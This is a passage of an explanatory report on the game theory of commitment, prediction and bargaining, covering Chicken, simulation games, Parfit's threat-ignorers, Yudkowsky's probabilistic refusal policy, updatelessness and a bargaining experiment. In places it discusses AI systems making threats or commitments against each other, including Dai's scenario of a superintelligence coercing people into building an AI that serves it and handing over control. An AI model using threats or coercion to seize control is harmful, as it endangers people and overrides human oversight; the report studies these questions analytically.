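In Chicken, the effect of prediction depends on what would have happened without it. Subsidised simulation leaves only the equilibrium in which the simulated driver goes Straight and the simulator swerves. The simulator's payoff falls from 3 to 1 if it would otherwise have led, falls from 1.9 to 1 if the players would have been in the symmetric equilibrium, and stays at 1 if it would have swerved anyway. With these payoffs, the symmetric equilibrium is better for the simulator than following. Kovařík and colleagues, however, describe the symmetric equilibrium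 of such games as worse for both players than either of the others, and so suggest that simulation could even benefit the simulator. This is true of some related games. For example, two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues may fail to coordinate and end up apart, which is worse for each of them than following the other.

The simulated driver also has to be sure that the simulator will look. Suppose that simulating is optional in Chicken and lowers the simulator's payoff by 0.1. The two lopsided equilibria remain, but the symmetric one disappears because knowing the other driver's choice would raise the simulator's payoff from 1.9 to 2.8, before subtracting the 0.1. In the equilibrium that replaces it, the simulator looks nine times in eleven and otherwise goes Straight without looking. The risk of meeting a driver who hasn't looked makes the simulated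 driver swerve about 99% of the time. The simulator gets 2.88 and the simulated driver gets 1. So a predictor can keep the upper hand if others believe that it sometimes acts without looking.

### How accurate does the prediction have to be?

Predictions are less reliable in practice than in the model. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. They also note that an agent might recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

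Suppose one driver, the leader, commits to Straight, and the other detects this with probability q. If the second driver detects it, they swerve and the leader gets 3. If not, they go Straight one time in ten, as in the symmetric equilibrium, and the leader expects 1.9. The leader's expected payoff is therefore 3q + 1.9(1 − q), or 1.9 + 1.1q.

| Chance of detection | Leader expects | Follower expects | Chance of a crash |
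|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50% | 2.45 | 0.55 | 5% |
| 90% | 2.89 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 0% |

The gain from committing is 1.1q, so it rises steadily as the follower gets better at predicting. The gain from being first rather than second rises only slightly, from 1.8 to 2.

The follower's column shows why an agent might want to predict better anyway. Against a leader who has already committed, perfect detection raises the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 1. But detection also affects whether the leader commits. Suppose the leader gives up 0.5 to commit. Committing is then worthwhile only if 1.1q is more than 0.5, or q is above about 45%. A follower with a 40% chance of detection faces no commitment and gets 1.9. If the chance rises to 50%, the leader starts to commit, and the follower's payoff drops to 0.55.

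These figures are for a follower who sticks to the old odds when it detects nothing. It could instead go Straight unless it detects a commitment. A driver who commits against this policy expects 3q − 8(1 − q), or 11q − 8, compared with 1 for swerving, so committing is worthwhile only if q is above 9/11, or about 82%. Below that, the follower can use this policy to make the other driver swerve, and so get the 3 itself. Above it, the other driver does better by going Straight whatever the follower does when it detects nothing, because the follower will detect the commitment and swerve often enough to make the risk of a crash worth taking.

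A secret commitment is normally useless in Chicken, but against a predictor it works as well as a public one. Prediction does not make a choice binding, though. That hardly matters in Chicken, but in the commitment game the column player would rather switch from Right to Left once the row player has settled on Up. If the column player were free to switch, a row player who predicts well would foresee the switch and play Down. To lead in that game, the column player needs both a row player who can predict it and a way to bind itself.

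### Unpredictable choices

A simulated player might try to escape prediction by choosing at random. This doesn't work in the original model, because the simulator also learns the outcome of the random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns only the probability of each choice, as when an agent's code is readable but uses a source of randomness that nobody can predict.

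They prove that every equilibrium of the original game then remains an equilibrium, however much payoff a player gives up to simulate. In Chicken, a simulator that expects the other driver to go Straight one time in ten learns nothing from a simulation that only confirms those odds, so both drivers can still get 1.9. Randomness also preserves some cooperation that perfect prediction would prevent. For example, the founder in the earlier example can generate a random password, which a partner who knows only the odds can't steal.

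But randomness does not protect the simulator from commitments, and it can even raise the leader's payoff. In the commitment game with subsidised simulation, the column player can commit to playing Left just under a third of the time. The row player's best response is still Up, so the column player gets almost 2.33, compared with 2 from always playing Right. The row player's payoff, before the subsidy, falls from 1 to about 0.67.

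This kind of fine-tuning can backfire when simulating lowers the simulator's own payoff. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues give a version of the trust game in which Alice gains 20 if she trusts a robot that cooperates and loses 100 if it cheats. Its owner, Bob, could submit a robot that always cooperates. But Alice would still trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, so Bob is tempted to submit that instead. The same reasoning leads him to lower the rate to about 83%, where Alice barely breaks even by trusting the robot and can't make up the payoff she loses by simulating it. She then stops simulating, and without simulating the robot she doesn't trust it.

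A partial-trust option can restore the deal. Suppose it gains Alice 10 if the robot cooperates and loses her 25 if it cheats. If the robot's rate of cooperation falls below about 88%, she switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he has a reason to keep the rate at that level. Full trust then earns Alice about 5.9. If simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both profit. But if the simulated player can see the simulator's move before choosing its own, this kind of simulation provably never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game.

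### What if both agents can predict?

In these models, only one side can simulate the other. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues point to related work by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass on "translucent" players. Each player settles on a plan, and if one departs from its plan, the other has some chance of noticing in time to respond. In effect, each has a free but unreliable simulation of the other.

This can support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If both plan to cooperate, a player who defects instead gets 3 if the other doesn't notice, and 1 if the other notices and defects too. Defecting is therefore worse than cooperating on average if the chance of being noticed is more than half.

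The same ability does not deter aggressive moves in Chicken. Suppose both drivers plan to swerve, and one switches to Straight. The deviating driver gets 3 whether or not the other notices, because the other's best response is still to swerve. Mutual prediction discourages an aggressive move only if the best response to that move hurts whoever made it.

If both drivers predict perfectly and always make best responses, their predictions are consistent only when one goes Straight and the other swerves. Prediction alone does not determine which driver swerves. The driver who chooses without waiting for a prediction becomes the leader, so each has a reason not to predict the other. Other work on mutual simulation gives the players more abilities, for example by letting programs read each other and decide whether to cooperate based on what they find.

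### What would make prediction a defence?

Predicting how an opponent would respond to a commitment is more useful than predicting what the opponent will do. Better prediction helps a leader decide when to commit. Suppose one driver in twenty never swerves. A leader who throws out the steering wheel without knowing which kind of driver they face expects 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 8 = 2.45. A leader who can recognise the stubborn drivers will swerve for them and commit against the rest, which raises the expected payoff to 2.9.

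A predictor can therefore protect itself if it foresees the opponent's commitment early enough to commit first. If a driver foresees that the opponent will throw out their steering wheel at noon unless the driver has already done so, the driver can throw out their own at eleven. This works only if the opponent's plan depends on what the predictor does and the opponent learns of the earlier commitment in time. In the number game, the agent could bind itself to writing 9 before simulating the human, but a human who hadn't heard about this would still write 9, and both would get nothing.

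The other way for the predicting agent to protect itself is to stop making best responses. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always makes a best response, so it never carries out a threat that would hurt itself. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. In Slepnev's game, the human writes 9 only because they expect the agent to write 1. If the human knew that the agent would write 5 whatever it predicted, writing 9 would get them nothing, and they would do best to write 5 as well.

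## Can an agent remove the advantage by refusing to yield?

A driver who throws out the steering wheel gains only if the other driver swerves. Suppose the follower sees the commitment and goes Straight anyway with probability r. The leader's expected payoff is then 3(1 − r) − 8r, or 3 − 11r. If r is 0.1, this is 1.9, the same as the leader would expect without committing. Each driver also goes Straight with probability 0.1 in the symmetric equilibrium, so the follower can remove the leader's gain by driving as if it hadn't seen the commitment.

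Once the leader has committed, though, refusing leaves the follower worse off. A follower who swerves gets 1, while one who goes Straight one time in ten gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. Refusing helps a follower only if the prospect of it deters some leaders from committing. Suppose every leader would commit against a follower known to yield, but only some would commit against a follower known to refuse slightly more than one time in ten. The refuser gets about 1.9 with each leader it deters and about 0.1 with each of the others, so it beats the yielder's 1 if it deters more than half of them. A follower who always refuses gets −8 with each leader it fails to deter, so it beats the yielder only if fewer than one leader in eleven commits anyway.

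Refusing to yield hurts the follower less in some other games. When two firms compete on output, the follower can push the leader's earnings back from 18 to 16 by making 3⅓ units instead of 3, which lowers its own earnings only from 9 to 8.89. Chicken allows no such small adjustment, because a driver either swerves or doesn't.

### Parfit's threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether people would do better to become the kind of person who doesn't give in. He called "I'll do X unless you do Y" a warning if X would be worse only for the listener, and a threat if X would be worse for both. A driver without a steering wheel is making a threat, since a crash would be worse for both drivers.

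Parfit imagines a population in which nobody can hide their intentions and nobody knowingly does what is worse for themselves. A "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out their threats, can demand the largest share of every joint project, or even enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone. The others can defend themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. Threat-fulfillers can see that threatening a threat-ignorer would only hurt themselves, so they have no reason to try.

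In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island. One has a bomb that could destroy it, becomes a threat-fulfiller, and makes the other work as a slave. Killing the bomb's owner wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless the owner regularly dials a secret number. So the slave becomes a threat-ignorer, the owner can see this, and the threats stop. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the owner threatens to blow up the island unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and both die.

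Parfit thinks it was rational for the former slave to become a threat-ignorer, because doing so would almost certainly bring freedom at a small risk. But he thinks it was irrational to refuse the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for the former slave and better for no one. Parfit calls such a person "rationally irrational".

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed and held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was worth acquiring. He at first accepted that this made it rational to refuse the coconut, but later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the story to meet this condition. Suppose the disposition once saved the former slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's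 view then implies that the former slave should keep the coconut and die shortly before the rescuers could free them.

This dispute matters for deterrence because the leader has to believe that the follower will refuse. If a follower thinks that giving in will be rational when the time comes, a leader may expect it to give in. Parfit accepts that people might have to make themselves believe that ignoring threats is rational before they could ignore them or convince others that they would. Convincing others is harder still for people who can partly hide their intentions. Ignoring a small threat proves little, because someone who would give in to a large one has the same reason to appear firm.

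Parfit also argued that a threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody else ignores threats, and that a threat-ignorer gains most when everyone else is a threat-fulfiller, though even then the threat-ignorer is no better off than in a world without threats. Each person therefore does best by becoming someone who carries out their own threats and ignores other people's. But if everyone does this, they may all end up worse off, because any threat that someone foolishly makes will end in disaster.

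The slave's escape also depended on an oversight by the owner, who, as Parfit remarks, had foolishly not threatened to ignore such a change in the slave's disposition. If the owner had bound themselves to set off the bomb even if the slave came to ignore threats, the change would have been fatal.

### Giving in most of the time

A follower can limit the damage by refusing only as often as deterrence requires. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a policy for the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who accepts anything better than nothing will be offered $1. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Ultimatum Game* that refusing every offer below a fair $5 isn't safe either, because two agents who disagree by one cent about what is fair would both leave with nothing.

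Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder always accepts if the proposer demands $5 or less. If the proposer demands a larger amount x, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/x. The proposer then expects just under x × 5/x = $5, so the proposer does better by demanding $5. If the proposer demands $6, for example, the responder accepts just under five times in six. On average, the proposer gets just under $5, the responder gets about $3.33, and about $1.67 is lost.

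| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer expects, just under | Responder expects, about | Lost on average, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

To get "just under" 5/x, Yudkowsky suggests raising it to the power of 1.01. Someone who demands $6 then gets about one cent less than $5 on average, and someone who demands $9 gets about three cents less. The penalty is deliberately tiny. In a passage from Yudkowsky's fiction that *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes, the policy is meant to remove the incentive to exaggerate one's fair share, not to retaliate, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. The responder bears nearly all the loss from the disagreement. Yudkowsky devised an early form of the idea in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining rule can both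 avoid all waste and give agents no reason to lie about what they want.

The same method works in Chicken. Mikhail Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives an example in which a driver who commits to going Straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 in a crash, while a fair outcome is worth 2. The other driver swerves 97% of the time, so the committed driver gets 1.85 on average. A driver needs to refuse less often when the crash is worse. With the milder crash in this report's example, tossing a coin to decide who goes Straight gives each driver 2 on average, so a driver who considers that fair has to refuse slightly more than one time in eleven.

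Samin stresses that it makes no difference when the other side committed. A responder who follows the policy accepts a demand for $6 with the same probability whether the proposer committed to it a minute ago or a century ago, so nobody gains by committing early.

In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky argued from this that commitment races happen only among agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said this was why *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that consider only expected consequences. But he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would be any wiser, since standard accounts of rationality recommend making a best response. Wei Dai, who has worked on these problems since 2009, doubted that even the theory was settled. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, and Dai didn't know how to turn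 that into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky writes in his own article that nobody has derived a formal solution.

### How well does refusal hold up?

People already reject low offers often enough that those offers earn less on average than an equal split. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. Proposers would average $4.80 by offering an equal split, $4.74 by offering $4, $3.15 with $3 and $1.80 with $1. These responders were much harsher than the policy requires. About 85% of proposers in such experiments offer at least $4. Responders are also far more willing to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more. This is good evidence that refusal restrains people who expect it, but weaker evidence that it restrains opponents who fixed their demands before they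 had any idea whom they would face.

A few responders who accept low offers too often can undo the deterrent. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, so a proposer who demands $7 expects $4.90. Yudkowsky calculates that if more than one responder in 14 would accept that offer 90% of the time, demanding $7 becomes more profitable than demanding $5. The others could refuse more often to make up for this, but they would lose more money whenever someone demanded $7 anyway.

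Repeated offers are another weakness. A reader of Samin's post imagined a proposer who starts with a tiny offer and raises it slightly after each refusal, leaving the responder with a fair share at best. The responder could resolve to refuse any later offer that is still unfair, but according to a reply to this reader, a proposer could then demand $9 and, if refused, offer an equal split. At the acceptance rates in the table, this earns the proposer about $7.20 on average. The fix suggested in the reply was to reject every opening offer from such a proposer and apply those rates only to the last one. Such rules might also block honest second offers, for example from someone who had since learned that the deal was worth more.

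The policy also requires the follower to know what counts as a demand. A driver should swerve for a boulder that rolls into the road, and a farmer shouldn't turn down a harvest for being unfairly small. But then an agent could gain by making itself look like a boulder. Samin and Yudkowsky would treat a boulder differently if someone had put it there to make others swerve. If someone had built a robot to demand $9, Yudkowsky would give it the money at most 55% of the time. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* defended this by arguing that refusal punishes the earlier decision to build the robot. The post's author replied that refusal would then have to influence builders whose minds may be too simple to foresee it, but on reflection thought it might be able to.

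Refusing to yield also doesn't help against what Parfit calls a warning. Another of Samin's readers gives the example of a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The lender loses nothing by repossessing it, and a homeowner who refuses to yield loses the house.

### Will the other side adapt?

Yudkowsky's policy works by giving the other side a reason to be fair, but an agent that has already committed can't respond to that reason. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that the policy therefore requires assuming either that almost all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or that the other agent chooses its policy as a best response to yours.

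DiGiovanni sees little reason to count on the other agent lowering its demand because you have committed to refuse. You don't choose your policy as a best response to the other agent's, because that would let it exploit you, and it can reason the same way. It may expect many agents to give in to an unconditional demand, and so fix a high one without looking at your policy. If your commitment to refuse is a reason for it to ask for less, its commitment to ask for more is also a reason for you to accept.

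The first assumption would hold if intelligence led all agents to reason alike. DiGiovanni expects this for many kinds of problem, but not for bargaining. The best way to bargain depends on whom you are bargaining with, so two highly capable agents with different histories may have learned different methods. Even if they share a decision theory, they may disagree about what other agents are like or which evidence matters. They may also have to bargain long before they reach their full capability.

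Kokotajlo objected that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited, whatever its opponents are like, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. DiGiovanni accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because an opponent can still hurt the agent by carrying out a threat at a loss. Even an intelligent opponent could end up doing this if it made a commitment that looked profitable at the time and then encountered an agent that never gives in.

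### Whose idea of fairness?

Agents that all follow Yudkowsky's policy may still disagree about what is fair. Suppose Alice and Bob are splitting $10, and Alice thinks they should get $5 each, while Bob thinks he should get $7. If Bob demands $7, Alice accepts just under five times in seven, so Bob expects just under $5 and Alice about $2.14. If Alice proposes an equal split, Bob accepts just under three times in five, so each expects just under $3. In either case, the proposer would do slightly better by offering the split the other considers fair, which would guarantee Bob $5 in the first case and Alice $3 in the second.

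The researcher Martín Soto made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky. One agent can commit to checking what the other considers fair, and to punishing it according to how far that is from the first agent's own view. If the other agent makes a best response, it will adopt the first agent's idea of fairness. The argument for Yudkowsky's policy also supports this commitment, but with the opposite effect. An agent has reason to stand firm if it expects its opponent to adapt, and to adapt if it expects its opponent to stand firm.

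Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives neither side anything to gain from outthinking the other. He denies that superintelligences would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, with the winner taking $9. If one of them met an opponent foolish enough to compete this way, it could refuse everything below $9, and the opponent could not change this by becoming more sophisticated.

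Soto replied that "don't reward attempts to be more sophisticated" is itself an idea of fairness, though a more abstract one, and that Yudkowsky had given no reason why most superintelligences would share it. A young superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and choosing their best responses, and so want to be stubborn. An agent that refuses to yield to a stubborn one also loses whatever the stubborn one was offering.

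*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, a post from July 2026, considers a responder who says "offer me less than $5 and we both get nothing." This is a threat by Parfit's definition, so an agent that never gives in to threats should ignore it and offer $1. Some readers answered that a threat is a departure from some natural default, but nobody could say how to define that default in general. Others appealed to fairness, which one reader thought had to come from outside game theory. If Alice wants to divide some apples equally, Bob can object that each apple gives him two units of utility and her only one. But doubling his utility numbers wouldn't change any of his choices, so comparing these numbers can't determine who should get more.

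Most agents might settle on an equal split of $10 anyway because it is so obvious. Disagreement seems more likely when the two sides want different things and have no common currency. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems disagree over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions and end up at war. Yudkowsky once suggested that such agents could retreat in steps. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair and offers a series of deals that are worse for both sides, but especially for itself, until the two series meet.

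DiGiovanni likes the procedure but doubts that everyone would join it. An AI that is confident it can make its opponent back down might reason that it would do better to stay out, because the procedure makes disagreement less harmful and so encourages the opponent to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on safe Pareto improvements partly because they don't require agents to agree on what is fair.

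### Does bargaining get easier as agents get smarter?

Soto argues that superintelligences won't necessarily solve this problem, because bargaining gets harder as the players become more capable. A Go player who improves will find it easier to beat a given human, but not to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents will find better ways to reach agreements that waste nothing, but each will also find better ways to cheat the system and take a bit more. Soto grants that the first ability may grow faster than the second, but this would have to be shown and doesn't follow from the agents' being smart.

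The arithmetic of refusal is no harder against a clever proposer, because 5/x stays the same. But a clever proposer can disguise an unfair demand as a fair one, or as a fixed obstacle such as a boulder. Kokotajlo recognised this problem when he sketched an AI that makes ordinary decisions by their expected consequences but refuses anything that an internal test classifies as exploitation. The AI's safety depends on that test, and a much smarter opponent could search for exploitative demands that the test misses.

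Kokotajlo is nevertheless fairly optimistic. Bullying is attractive to an agent that is confident the agents it meets will give in. If many agents resist, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and others may join forces against it. He also thinks that few agents will start out making decisions purely by calculating consequences. Humans have inherited defences against exploitation from evolution and culture, and AI systems may pick up similar ones.

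In Chicken, a few followers who refuse to yield can remove the advantage of committing. If one follower in ten always goes Straight against a committed leader and the rest always swerve, leaders gain nothing by committing, so the nine who swerve are protected too. But if leaders can recognise the resisters, they can commit only against the rest. Better prediction therefore limits the protection to the resisters themselves.

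Wei Dai was less hopeful that AI systems would resist threats. People often give in to threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists, so AI systems that learn from humans or defer to them may do no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai answered that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and hand over control.

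With the payoffs used here, a driver that must decide before knowing whom it faces will commit only if it believes that more than 90% of followers will yield. For Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo to be right, capable agents must expect more than 10% to resist when they decide whether to commit, either because such agents reason alike or because they have seen others refuse. Resisters don't deter agents that don't know about them. DiGiovanni and Soto's view requires some powerful agents to be more confident that others will yield, or to mind a crash so little that the risk seems worth taking. DiGiovanni doesn't expect such agents to be the norm. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating this as assured.

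## What if both agents refuse to let the other's commitment affect them?

An agent can arrange beforehand that the other's commitment will make no difference to what it does, either by not looking at the commitment or by looking but acting as it would have chosen to before it knew. This differs from refusing a demand after seeing it, since a follower who does that has still let the demand affect its decision.

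### Not looking

People sometimes deliberately make themselves unreachable to gain the advantage Schelling saw in bargaining by post. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes an example from his later book, in which a firm hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency and can no longer hear its debtors' pleas or threats. In the 1956 essay, Schelling adds that it can help not to know which ceremonies the other side treats as binding. If the other side knows of this ignorance, it realises that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

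A reader of *The Commitment Races problem* applied the idea to the game of Chicken. A driver who wears a blindfold can't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so throwing it out achieves nothing. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The reader also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps to indicate whether the other car has swerved, so that a blindfolded driver could still avoid a crash.

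Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold, because the first driver learns from the scanner that the other car is still coming and swerves. The reader answered that leaving out the scanner helps only if the other driver knows it is missing. Kokotajlo argued more generally that a blindfold blocks information in only one direction. The wearer can't see out, but the other driver can still see the wearer, which is what a leader needs. Wearing a blindfold is therefore much like making a commitment, because the wearer commits to acting on existing beliefs in the hope that the other driver will notice and adapt.

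Suppose each driver decides, in plain view, whether to wear a blindfold. If only one does, that driver goes Straight and gets 3, while the other sees this, swerves and gets 1. If both do, they are choosing simultaneously and expect 1.9 each. Against a blindfolded opponent, then, a driver expects 1.9 with a blindfold and gets 1 without it. Against an opponent who looks, a blindfolded driver gets 3, the highest payoff in the game. Both drivers therefore wear blindfolds and expect 1.9 each, the same as if neither could commit.

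### Looking without responding

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. Suppose someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100). Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $100. Most agents would then refuse, so they would have received nothing on tails, but an updateless agent would still pay.

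The same reasoning applies to a driver who sees the other throw out the steering wheel. Swerving is now the best response. But if the other driver could predict this driver's policy, a policy of going Straight regardless might have deterred them from throwing out the wheel. An updateless driver who judges that this policy was the best one to have will still go Straight.

Yudkowsky disputes the claim that updateless agents are afraid of information. He argues that learning something only tells such an agent which part of its policy applies, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless an opponent would punish it for knowing something, even at a loss to the opponent. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but thinks the same problem arises when the agent decides in advance which of its actions will depend on which information. If its choice depends on what the opponent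 has demanded, it can avoid a crash, but the opponent can also use demands to steer it.

### Back to simultaneous Chicken

If neither agent's choice depends on the other's, neither is a leader or a follower, even if one commits earlier. Going first then has no advantage over going second. But as DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, two updateless agents that avoid responding to each other's demands are basically playing simultaneous Chicken again. Each will go Straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve.

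With the payoffs used here, "confident enough" means more than 90% confident that the other will swerve. An agent that puts probability b on the other going Straight expects 3(1 − b) − 8b, or 3 − 11b, from going Straight and 2 − b from swerving, so going Straight is better if b is below 10%.

| First agent's belief that the other goes Straight | Second agent's belief | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
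| 5% | 5% | Both go Straight | −8, −8 |
| 5% | 15% | First goes Straight, second swerves | 3, 1 |
| 15% | 15% | Both swerve | 2, 2 |

In the first row, each agent expects a payoff of 2.45, but they are certain to crash. Each reasoned correctly from a belief that happened to be wrong about this opponent.

The symmetric equilibrium, in which each driver expects 1.9, assumes that both drivers' beliefs are correct. DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that updateless agents will start from the same beliefs. Suppose half of all agents think there is a 5% chance that the other driver will go straight, so they go straight themselves, while the other half think the chance is 15% and swerve. A quarter of random meetings then end in a crash, and the confident agents average −2.5 while the cautious ones average 1.5. Confident agents do at least as well as cautious ones only if no more than one agent in ten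 is confident. An agent could learn this by watching others, but the evidence wouldn't change its behavior if it had already committed to a policy that ignores it.

Soto describes this as a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. An agent that learns about its opponent can avoid crashes but becomes easier to push around, while one that ignores what it learns keeps its bargaining power but depends on the beliefs it started with. An agent can't escape this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, the opponent can influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent gains nothing by learning.

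An agent that knew exactly when each fact would be useful would not face this trade-off, because it could commit to using the fact only then. Real agents rarely know this. They may find that some kinds of information are usually safe to learn, and Soto thinks it possible that superintelligences will coordinate well on this basis. But Soto considers it less likely than not that most of them will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will easily avoid commitment races.

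It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. Soto compares a strongly updateless agent to a gambler who maximises expected wealth by betting everything on a favourable game. Such gamblers tend to go broke sooner than those who bet only part of their money. An agent that always responds to its opponent avoids this kind of ruin, but may gradually lose its resources to opponents that exploit it.

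### Commitments that overlooked something

Some bad commitments come from failing to think of a possibility, rather than from misjudging how likely it is. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post, proposes a remedy and illustrates it with a version of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first, and she sees that move before making her own. If her policy is to go Straight whatever she sees, the other driver swerves and she gets 3. If her policy is to swerve when she sees the other driver go Straight, that driver goes Straight and she gets 1.

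Now suppose the predictor has a probability p of being "crazy" and going Straight whatever Alice's policy is. With the payoffs used here, always going Straight gives Alice an expected payoff of 3(1 − p) − 8p, or 3 − 11p, while being willing to swerve gives her 1. She should therefore always go Straight if p is below 2/11, or about 18%.

But Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go Straight and expects the predictor to swerve. When she sees it go Straight, the possibility occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability she should have assigned to a crazy predictor at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability. She swerves if she decides on 50%, but still goes Straight if she decides on 10%.

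A normal predictor can exploit the open-minded Alice who decides on 50%. It goes Straight because this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. The post accepts this because, if half of all predictors really are crazy, always going Straight would earn Alice −2.5 on average, while swerving earns her 1. The post also considers a version in which she returns to her old plan whenever changing it would let someone exploit her, but concludes that this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

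DiGiovanni thinks open-mindedness may fix commitments that an agent made because it overlooked something. One of Kokotajlo's two warring AI systems might have insisted on the Nash solution only because it had never thought of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in which case it could revise its policy after meeting the other system. But open-mindedness doesn't help if both systems know both solutions and each expects the other to give in.

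An open-minded agent may also have a reason to become closed-minded. According to the post, other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. In the example, a normal predictor that knew Alice was closed-minded would swerve.

### Observations and calculations

An agent can be updateless about the results of its own calculations as well as about what it observes. Suppose the earlier bet used the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit has the same reason to adopt a policy of paying. But it now has to ignore a fact of arithmetic when it pays, and in principle it faces the same question of whether to ignore the result for every other calculation it might do.

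In a discussion with Soto, another researcher proposed that agents be updateless about observations but always act on what they calculate. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it is this reason that makes commitment races so damaging. They would lose bets like the one about pi, but the researcher saw no reason to expect many such bets.

Soto had two objections. The first was that there may be no sharp line between what an agent calculates and what it observes, just as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is none between logical and factual truths. The researcher replied that an agent could count whatever it works out internally as a calculation, and Soto was willing to assume that superintelligences would agree on where the line falls.

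Soto was more worried by the second objection, that other agents may not follow the same rule. In Chicken, simulating the other driver is a calculation, so an agent that acts on the result can still end up swerving for a stubborn driver. Soto would happily adopt the rule if everyone else were sure to, but doubted that they would, since some agents may make commitments while their early beliefs still differ widely. The researcher accepted that the rule would sometimes lose, and preferred this to the difficulties of being updateless about logic. An agent following the rule could also bind itself when it saw a particular need to, but Soto pointed out that it would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much.

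### Experiments on chosen ignorance

People can learn to keep another player's commitment from affecting them by choosing not to see it. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen to bargain in pairs over 100 points. Each player demanded a number of points, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. In most versions, the second player could choose whether to see the first player's demand before replying. In theory, a second player who looks will get one point at most, because the first player can demand nearly everything, while a second player who is known not to look can expect an equal split, the obvious compromise.

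Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each. When the first player learned of the second player's decision before making a demand, the share of second players who chose not to look rose from under 40% initially to over 85% by the end, and averaged 70.7%. When the first player couldn't learn of the decision, only 18.2% chose not to look, and when the second player decided after the first player had made a demand, only 11.2% did.

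| Did the second player look? | Did the first player know? | First player earned | Second player earned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| No | No | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| Yes | No | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |

Visible ignorance raised the second player's earnings by about 15 points without lowering the first player's. First players who knew their partner hadn't looked demanded exactly 50 about 90% of the time. When they knew their partner had looked, they demanded 63 on average, and some second players reacted by asking for more than was left. Secret ignorance was the second player's worst choice, because first players still demanded about 60 and the second player couldn't adjust.

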